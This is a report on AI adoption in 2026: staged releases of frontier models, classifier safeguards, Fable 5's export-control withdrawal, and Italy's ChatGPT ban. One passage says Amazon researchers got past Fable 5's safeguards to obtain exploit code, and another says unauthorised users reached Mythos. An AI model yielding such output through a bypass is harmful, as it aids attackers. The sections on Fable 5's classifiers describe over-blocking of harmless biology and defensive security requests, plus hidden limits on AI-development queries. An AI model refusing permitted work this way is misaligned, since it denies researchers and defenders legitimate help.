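The US Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux, Buffington and colleagues, 2024) found that the share using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. The most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it was not applicable to their business.

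Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found in *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* that 20% of EU firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2025. Among firms that had considered AI but did not use it, the most common reason was a lack of expertise. This is compatible with the American survey, because a bakery that sees no use for AI will probably never consider it, so it would appear in the American answers but not in the European ones. Relevance seems to determine which firms consider AI, and a lack of skills then holds back many of those that do.

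An employer's attitude seems to have a large effect on whether workers use AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and software developers. About 83% used AI chatbots when their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% when it did not. In an earlier survey by the same economists, workers often named employers' restrictions and the need for training as obstacles. Subscription prices can explain little of this, because anyone could use a basic version of ChatGPT for free.

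A fall from 83% to 47% would cut the number of users by 43%. At the illustrative elasticity of 0.8 used earlier, a provider would have to double its price to cut total use by the same proportion. The comparison is rough because the number of users is not the same as the amount of use. Employers may also encourage AI because their staff are already keen on it, in which case withdrawing the encouragement would reduce the number of users by less than 43%.

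### What stated reasons leave out

These answers suggest that lower prices would not persuade many non-users to start. They are much less informative about a price rise, which would mainly affect people who already use AI. A design studio that pays $100 a month for AI would not be asked why it doesn't use AI, but it might stop if the price rose to $300.

The reasons firms give are also hard to separate. A restaurant owner who calls AI "not applicable" may mean that no product does stocktaking at a reasonable price. A firm that complains about cost may mean consultants, training and new software rather than tokens. If tokens would make up a tenth of its spending on AI, doubling their price would raise the total by 10%.

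Surveys of firms also usually count a company as a user whether one employee tries a chatbot or every department depends on AI. They can help explain why some firms have not started using AI, but not what limits its use at firms like Uber, where nearly every engineer already has the tools and the problem is now their cost.

Whether AI is relevant to a business can change too. The American firms gave their answers in early 2024, before agents could do a day's work on their own. As AI becomes useful to more businesses, some that had no use for it will start comparing its price with its benefits, and prices may then have more influence on how many firms adopt it.

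## Restricted and staged releases of the strongest models

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released several strong models to selected customers first, or blocked some uses of them, largely because of what people might do with them. Unlike most changes to prices and caps, these restrictions were meant to control who got AI first. They changed the order of access and the kind of use much more than the total amount of use.

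### Why defenders might go first

A model that can find flaws in software helps both defenders, who maintain the software, and attackers, who want to break into it. Differential access means giving defenders the strongest version before others. The head start is useful only if defenders find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch and get users to install it before attackers have an equally good model.

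The benefit is roughly

flaws fixed in time = flaws fixed per month × months of head start

If the volunteers who maintain a program can fix 50 flaws a month, a six-month head start lets them fix 300, whether the model finds 500 flaws or 50,000.

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The head start would then end between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools.

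A broader version of this argument is that society needs time to adapt to any powerful technology, which is what Altman meant by letting society "harden". Delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. A hospital with outdated software, no access to the model and nobody to install updates will be just as vulnerable after a six-month delay.

Restricting a model can also hurt defenders. When the US government asked OpenAI to limit a release, the company objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such limits keep the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. The head start also has dangers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges new risks in a period when people discover flaws quickly but patch them slowly. A list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

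### Project Glasswing and the dispute over its size

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could scan their own code for flaws. The model can find and exploit such flaws largely by itself. Most of the organisations build or maintain software that many others depend on.

Later that spring Anthropic planned to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House objected because officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve about 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was one of the agencies using it. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, was among the officials who thought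 Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

A small group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

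It is hard to tell which reason mattered more. The accounts of the objection rely on unnamed officials, and a company that sells computing has a reason to deny a shortage. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. If officials had objected only to the number of organisations with access, a total of 200 should have worried them more than 120. The security requirements for new partners may have reassured them, or capacity may have improved. A week later Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The lower price suggests that it was cheaper to run, though companies also cut prices for other reasons.

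The reason for a restriction matters for pacing because it affects when the restriction ends. A restriction based on security can last until defenders have fixed enough flaws or the company has better safeguards. One based on capacity ends when new servers arrive, whether or not anyone is safer, and until then the US government gets access ahead of others who are waiting.

The June group came from more than 15 countries and included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This reverses the order that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, in which the most dangerous sectors adopt last. Their model concerns harm from a sector's own use of AI, whereas here the harm comes from attackers, and a water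 company reduces that harm by scanning its own code.

Even after the expansion, Glasswing had about 200 partners. The low end of Anthropic's estimate is that 200,000 organisations and individuals need this kind of tool, which would mean the programme had reached about 0.1% of them.

### Flaws found, flaws fixed and attacks prevented

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

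Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Checking and patching them went more slowly than finding them. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these flaws and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

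Anthropic said it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually have before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably overlooked some patches. It also acknowledged adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That claim is harder to accept, because the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. But those simulations test more than finding flaws, and outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's findings.

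Later counts support Schneier's complaint about patches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger in September for VulnCheck, a security company. Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings by then, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger, and maintainers had fixed 202. The 90-day period had ended for every flaw reported by 22 May, so it no longer explains the low number. Two months later the count of fixes had risen only to 217, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

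Glasswing must have led to more than the 217 fixes, because Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws by May. The figure probably covers flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers and leaves out most of those that partners fixed in their own code. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws by October, but verified flaws may still be unpatched.

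Companies seem to fix flaws much faster when the code is their own. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. This supports adding partners to Glasswing, since each one brings its own engineers and increases the number of flaws fixed per month. It also supports the view that a widely available weaker model can do more for security than a stronger one restricted to a few users.

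None of these numbers measures how many attacks the programme prevented. Attackers might never have found most of the flaws, and a patch protects only the users who install it. Anthropic's May update describes one crime that Mythos Preview helped to stop, a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million at a partner bank. The criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, so the model helped by detecting fraud, not by finding a software flaw. Comparing break-ins at organisations that had early access with those at similar organisations that did not would provide better evidence.

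### Fable 5 and restrictions on particular requests

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, about two months after the restricted launch of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards, which restrict particular requests instead of particular customers.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5. At launch they looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. If a classifier detected one of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned to let a small number of biologists use it without the biology safeguards.

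One week before the release, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer, including itself, with sufficiently robust safeguards, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. Fable 5's first safeguards were strong but imprecise, and blocked nearly all biology requests, including harmless ones. Anthropic chose this broad block because narrowing it first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so restricting some requests let everyone else adopt the model sooner.

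Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. A low overall share can hide a large effect on a small group. If biologists accounted for 40 of every 1,000 sessions and the classifier caught all 40, only 4% of sessions would be affected, but the biologists could not use the new model for their work.

Defenders had a similar problem. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 redirected his routine work on detecting and investigating attacks to Opus 4.8. If his experience was typical, the safeguards delayed some of the defenders whom differential access should put first.

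Anthropic first tightened its restrictions on Fable 5 and then loosened them. US export controls forced it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June to 1 July, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Anthropic admitted that the classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change on 7 August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. People could then ask about symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

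Some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session with Fable 5.1 in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, as saying that the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Perla's company benefits when customers use several models, and he gave no figures. Still, a developer who loses work to a false alarm might plausibly try a competitor.

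At first Fable 5 also had hidden limits on some requests about AI development. Anthropic apologised and made them visible within days (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). It had hidden them because users can probe visible limits for weaknesses, so visible limits take longer to build. But users who do not know about a limit may blame the model for a poor answer, and cannot apply for an exemption. Outsiders also cannot measure how much use a hidden limit affects.

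Anthropic also staged Fable 5's rollout to subscribers, but it did so because computing capacity was limited. It planned to include the model in paid plans until 22 June and then charge extra for it until there was enough capacity. Access would have become more restricted over time, which makes sense for managing demand but would be an odd way to give society time to prepare.

### GPT-5.6 and customers cleared by the government

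In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. An unnamed source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

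The preview began on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the government the names of customers and that officials responded with feedback. Critics complained that this informal system had no published criteria and no appeal process. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials were screening for security, nationality or something else, or whether they turned anyone down.

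The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, ran more tests, and OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. Accounts differ on whether the government had approved the release. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission, while a White House official said that companies did not need it.

Most customers waited 13 days for access. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took slightly longer to patch, two weeks on average, so a defender admitted on the first day would barely have had time to fix one, let alone get the patch to users. The delay was more useful for testing the model's safeguards, one of OpenAI's stated aims for the preview.

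The restriction also covered Terra and Luna, the cheaper models in the family. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale at twice the price, so for much ordinary work customers were waiting only for a lower price. Security may still have been a reason to include the smaller models, since OpenAI reported that all three models had improved at turning known flaws into working attacks.

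OpenAI's announcement doesn't estimate how the preview affected use, but the effect was probably small. At the rate customers used Sol on OpenRouter in the weeks after its release, they would have used about 0.9 trillion tokens in 13 days, less than 1% of what the marketplace handled in that time. Many developers who would have used Sol presumably used other models while they waited, so the loss in total use was even smaller. ChatGPT users and large companies, mostly missing from OpenRouter's records, could also keep using GPT-5.5.

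### GPT-6 Astra and a release in phases

Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's employees had used it for weeks before the launch on 3 September. The first outside customers were organisations that OpenAI had approved for Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme.

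After that, access depended on payment. Business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 Pro plans began to get Astra the next day, ahead of those on the $20 Plus plan, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026). OpenAI promised it to all these plans within days, but its announcement did not include free users.

A one-day head start is far too short to be useful to defenders. At launch, anyone with access could ask Astra to review code and write patches, but the restriction that mattered for security was its refusal to do more advanced tasks, such as creating a working attack to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI planned to relax these refusals for Daybreak customers over the following weeks.

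The delays did not match the danger OpenAI had measured. Most customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not cross the critical threshold, but many paying customers had Astra within a day or so even though it did. Astra's stronger safeguards may justify the difference, and OpenAI had been testing the model before the launch. But the government's request explains Sol's longer delay better than any difference in risk.

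Astra was also two and a half times as expensive as Sol, which cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens after OpenAI's price cut in August. As with Fable, the higher price probably kept some routine work on cheaper models, but it did little to keep out attackers. A $500 bill for tokens will hardly deter a criminal who expects to steal $1 million, but a volunteer who maintains free software might not be able to pay it.

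OpenAI may also have slowed adoption inside companies by turning Astra off by default for Enterprise customers. Employees could not use it until an administrator turned it on, and a cautious administrator could easily take longer than OpenAI's whole rollout. OpenAI did not report how many companies enabled the model. Without that number or figures for use at different prices, it is impossible to separate the effects of the phased rollout, the price and the default setting.

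### Steering adoption and slowing it

| Release | Who could use it first | How they qualified | How long others waited | Reported effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Importance of their software, with security requirements for newcomers | About two months for Fable 5, and longer for its full cybersecurity abilities | Counts of flaws found, but not of use |
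| Fable 5 | The public | Topic of each request | About two months for much everyday biology, and longer for professional research | Weaker model used in under 5% of sessions |
| GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | Government feedback on OpenAI's list | 13 days | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Organisations in Daybreak | OpenAI's approval, then type of paid plan | About a day for Business and Pro, longer for Plus | None |

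These restrictions were better at steering adoption than at slowing it. Fable 5 is the clearest example. Even if users had abandoned every session in which a safeguard intervened, completed sessions would have fallen by less than 5%. Yet the same safeguards kept professional biologists from using the model in their research for at least two months.

People who had to wait could usually keep using an older model. A programmer without GPT-5.6 still had GPT-5.5, and a company that wanted to automate its customer support had no reason to wait. Such delays therefore give displaced workers almost no extra time, but they can keep a dangerous ability away from most people for a while, which was the narrower aim of Anthropic and the government.

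That aim also requires keeping the restriction in place while the rest of the model spreads. Anthropic held back the whole of Mythos Preview for about two months, but it could keep restricting the model's cybersecurity abilities after millions of people had access to Fable 5. Restricting certain functions is easier to sustain than restricting a whole model, because most customers lose little and have less reason to leave. The restriction mostly burdens the minority who do legitimate work in the restricted field.

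### Who was left waiting

Organisations outside the United States often waited longer. BT, a telecommunications company, became the first British firm to join Glasswing publicly on 10 June, two months after the launch (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Others may have joined without announcing it. When the US government began to relax its export controls later that month, it first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

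Foreign governments had some access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both Mythos Preview and Fable 5. But permission to test a model is different from permission to use it to protect a country's hospitals or tax system, and the US government had a say in which customers could use the model that way during the GPT-5.6 preview.

People still waiting for access got some of the benefit. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a hospital in Brazil that uses the browser is safer too, provided it installs the update. But if only a few local hospitals use its patient-record software, an attack on that software would not affect 100 million people, so the developer would have had little chance of meeting the standard that most Glasswing partners met.

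## What happened when access was cut off

A sudden withdrawal ends all use of a model, so its effect on adoption is roughly the most that a price rise, usage cap or tiered access for that model could have achieved over the same period. If people switch to other models and use about as much AI as before, a higher price for the withdrawn model would not have slowed adoption much either.

The effects of a withdrawal ordered by a regulator are also easier to isolate than those of a change in price or limits. Providers often change prices and limits in response to demand, but the timing of a regulator's order usually has little to do with demand.

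### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

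The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected that this was routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models for such narrow failures would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it also said the order gave no details of the security concern, which made the government's case hard for outsiders to assess.

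The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a specific activity. The Commerce Department can send these letters privately, and Just Security notes that it has done so fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter to Anthropic cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited § 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require licences.

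These rules had not been applied to a chatbot before. When a foreigner uses Fable 5, the model stays on a server and only its reply reaches the user. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether the provider has then "exported" anything. Whether or not such orders are legitimate, the letter made a model unavailable worldwide within hours.

The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days offline.

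### Where Fable 5's users went

Anthropic's announcements about the withdrawal contain no usage figures. There also seems to be no public study of which models gained, whether total AI use fell, or how quickly people came back to Fable 5.

Even with good records, this would be a poor test of what happens when people lose a tool they depend on. Fable 5 had been available to the public for only three days. Few companies could have rebuilt their work around it in that time, and most could go back to whatever they had used the week before, so for them the withdrawal was more like a postponed launch. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but this is probably the number who could use it rather than the number who relied on it.

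A useful study would follow the same customers across all the models they use, as OpenRouter could do for purchases on its marketplace. It would compare organisations that used Fable 5 heavily from Tuesday 9 to Friday 12 June with similar organisations that had not tried it, and it should use the same weekdays in the following weeks.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the heavy users averaged 120 units of AI a day during the launch, including 60 on Fable 5, and 110 after it disappeared. The other organisations stayed at 100 throughout. The heavy users' use of Fable 5 fell by 60 units but their total use fell by only 10, so the other 50, or 83%, moved to other models. Some of the fall of 10 might have happened anyway, because people run extra experiments when a new model comes out.

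Anthropic could not check nationality, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. If American customers had kept access, they would have been a natural comparison group.

Customers also had fewer alternatives than usual, because GPT-5.6, the most obvious substitute for Fable 5, was unavailable to most people throughout the withdrawal. Figures from June might therefore understate how readily customers would switch to a strong competitor.

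Fable 5's return would be even harder to measure. It came back with its stricter classifier. Until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to buy credits. Two days later, GPT-5.6 opened to everyone. A slow recovery in Fable 5's use could reflect any of these changes rather than a lasting effect of the withdrawal.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

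Economists have much better data on an earlier withdrawal, in Italy. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. People elsewhere in western Europe kept access throughout, so researchers could compare them with Italians.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. They measured how output changed from the Monday and Tuesday before the ban to the Monday and Tuesday after it, and compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries.

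Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%. Over the next three working days, Italian releases did not differ significantly from normal.

The 50% fall became the paper's main result, but it is very uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 10% to 90%. The paper's three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users without an organisation.

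Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which has a larger sample of more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It covers the four working days before the ban and the four after. After the ban, Italians overall were no less likely to produce something on a given day. Less experienced users were about 8% more likely to do so, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not spot. This is plausible for the models of early 2023 but much less so for today's.

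In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the whole ban and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They measured output by counting new projects, proposals to add code to a project and saved changes to code. During the ban, Italian output was 6.4% lower than expected from the comparison with France and Portugal. After access returned, it was not significantly different from its earlier level.

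The weekly figures compare Italian output with the last week before the ban, after accounting for changes in France and Portugal:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the ban | −7.9% | −2.9% | −0.7% | −7.4% |
| After access returned | −1.3% | −2.0% | +0.6% | +5.8% |

Only the falls in the first and fourth weeks of the ban are statistically significant, and the fourth only by a lenient standard. Developers seem to adapt over the first three weeks, but the drop in the fourth does not fit that pattern. That week included 25 April, a Tuesday holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The study adjusts for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off.

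The two teams disagree most about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban. Output did not change significantly among the rest. Kreitmeir and Raschky found an increase among the newer half of users. The disagreement may be partly due to different measures. Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people produced, while Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether people produced anything that day, so beginners might have worked on more days but done less on each. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they used counts.

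The longer study is a better guide to the ban's overall effect, because the shorter one covers only four working days and so mostly captures people's first reactions. Its 6.4% fall in output is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the developers had been using it, and the ban affected nobody else, output among those users would have fallen by about 19%.

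Neither team measured how much people used AI. Their results are closer to a measure of what Weitzman called the cost of restraint, the value people lose when they give something up. A small fall in output could mean that people found other AI tools, or that they stopped using AI and managed well without it. The ban would have slowed adoption only in the second case.

### How Italians got around the ban

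Some people looked for a way back to ChatGPT. A virtual private network, or VPN, can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches in Italy about VPNs were 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky's comparison predicted, on a 0-to-100 scale of relative interest. The increase averaged 21 points over the working week and had largely disappeared by the end of it, perhaps because people had found what they needed.

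Someone who searched for a VPN may not have used one, so data on Tor, a network that hides where its users are, provide more direct evidence that people got around the ban. Use of Tor's "bridges", entry points that are hard to block, rose by about 10% in Italy that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. A national ban may therefore restrict AI use more in offices than at home, which might explain why their first paper found a fall only among users with an organisation.

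Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs barely affected their results, because they found similar effects in the first week alone, before VPN use was likely to be widespread. This assumption is doubtful, since searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day. If many developers kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the 6.4% understates how much output they would have lost without it. It is still a reasonable estimate of how much an easily evaded ban reduced output.

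Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant that the ban did not cover. Output fell by 5.2% on projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues treat these figures as similar and conclude that developers did not switch to Copilot in large numbers. The difference is within the margin of error, but switching would also produce a smaller fall in the languages Copilot fully supported, so some developers may have switched.

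### Service outages

Outages are much shorter than bans but far more common. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. Wu then examined their effects on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the release of new trading programs and the trades they make.

On the day of an eight-hour outage of AI coding services, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program was 33% below normal. It was 34% below normal two days later and rebounded on the third day. According to Wu, programs take several days to write and test, so an early interruption delays a release planned for later. The rebound suggests that programmers postponed much of the work instead of giving it up.

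Heavy demand can cause an outage, so the timing of an outage depends more on use than the timing of a regulator's order does. But releases of other kinds of program on Ethereum did not change, which makes it less likely that programmers were just less active at the time.

Trading programs that were already running carried on as usual, because they act within milliseconds, too fast to consult a large language model before each trade. Cutting off AI therefore slowed the creation of new automation but did not affect existing automation. A customer-support system that sends every question to a model, however, would stop working if it lost access to the model. A limit on access would therefore affect these two kinds of automation very differently, even if a company had used AI to build both.

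People can also keep some of the benefit of AI after a company restricts their access. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. Even when the assistant went down, they worked faster than they had before they started using it, apparently because they had learned from it.

Ethereum's records do not show which AI service a programmer used or whether anyone switched to another during an outage. Many outages affect only one provider, so the fall might have been larger than a third if programmers had been unable to switch. But during an outage of a few hours, waiting may be easier than moving a half-finished project to a different model.

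In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on it. Stock trading volume fell significantly during the outages, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). The effect was stronger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, when investors would have had something new to analyse. Like the Ethereum study, this shows that people were using AI for real work, but it doesn't measure how much AI use the outages prevented.

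### Temporary cut-offs and lasting limits

People behave differently if they expect access to return. On the day it withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. A customer who believed this had little reason to spend a month adapting software to a competitor's model. It made more sense to use an older model for urgent work and leave the rest until Fable 5 came back.

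Even customers who wanted to switch permanently might not have done so before access returned. Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers respond slowly to changes in price and capability. At that pace, about 28% of their eventual response would come within 18 days and 40% within the four weeks of Italy's ban. A withdrawal forces people to act at once, so their first response should be faster, but their lasting choices may still take months.

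Share prices give some idea of what people would expect from a longer ban. A study by Bertomeu and colleagues, as summarised by the asset manager Mirova, found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed similar European companies by about 8.7% during the ban. Four weeks without ChatGPT could hardly have done that much damage, since a company worth 15 years of profit would lose only about 0.5% of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter regulation of AI in general, though bad news unrelated to ChatGPT could also have affected these companies.

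A lasting limit could reduce total AI use by more or less than a short cut-off does. Some customers who would wait a few weeks for a model would give up their projects if they knew it was never coming back. Others would make the effort to switch to another model, and their AI use might then return to normal or even grow. A withdrawal shows the most that restricting one model can do in the first few weeks, but a permanent restriction could eventually do more.

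Repeated withdrawals might also become less effective. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. A company that has seen a model withdrawn in 90 minutes has good reason to keep a second provider ready, or to run an open-weight model on its own servers, so that it could switch within hours the next time someone restricts its main model.

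## Leakage to competitors, open models and unofficial channels

Customers who lose access to a model, or refuse to pay more for it, can switch to a rival's closed model, use an open-weight model, buy access from an unofficial reseller, or use a model that someone has trained to imitate the restricted one. Researchers have measured the capabilities of rival and open-weight models fairly well, but they know much less about how many customers switch to them, and very little about the unofficial routes.

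### Rival closed models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 in October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. The best models from three companies were within three points of each other, and Google had matched Fable 5.1 about six weeks after Fable's release.

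If Anthropic had doubled the price of Fable 5.1 that month, its customers could have switched to an equally capable model from either of two competitors. The index can't show how many would have switched. A bank may have approved only one supplier, and a programmer may prefer one model for reasons that benchmarks don't measure. Lisk estimates that customers substitute far more readily among closed models than between closed and open ones, which suggests that most of the leakage from a single company would go to its closed rivals. A good measure of this leakage would need to follow individual customers from one company to another after a price rise, and nobody has published such a study.

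### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag on general benchmarks. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are mostly longer for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

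The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have run their own tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI tested the same Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, on cybersecurity and overall. The most recent test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

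| Measured by | Type of test | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
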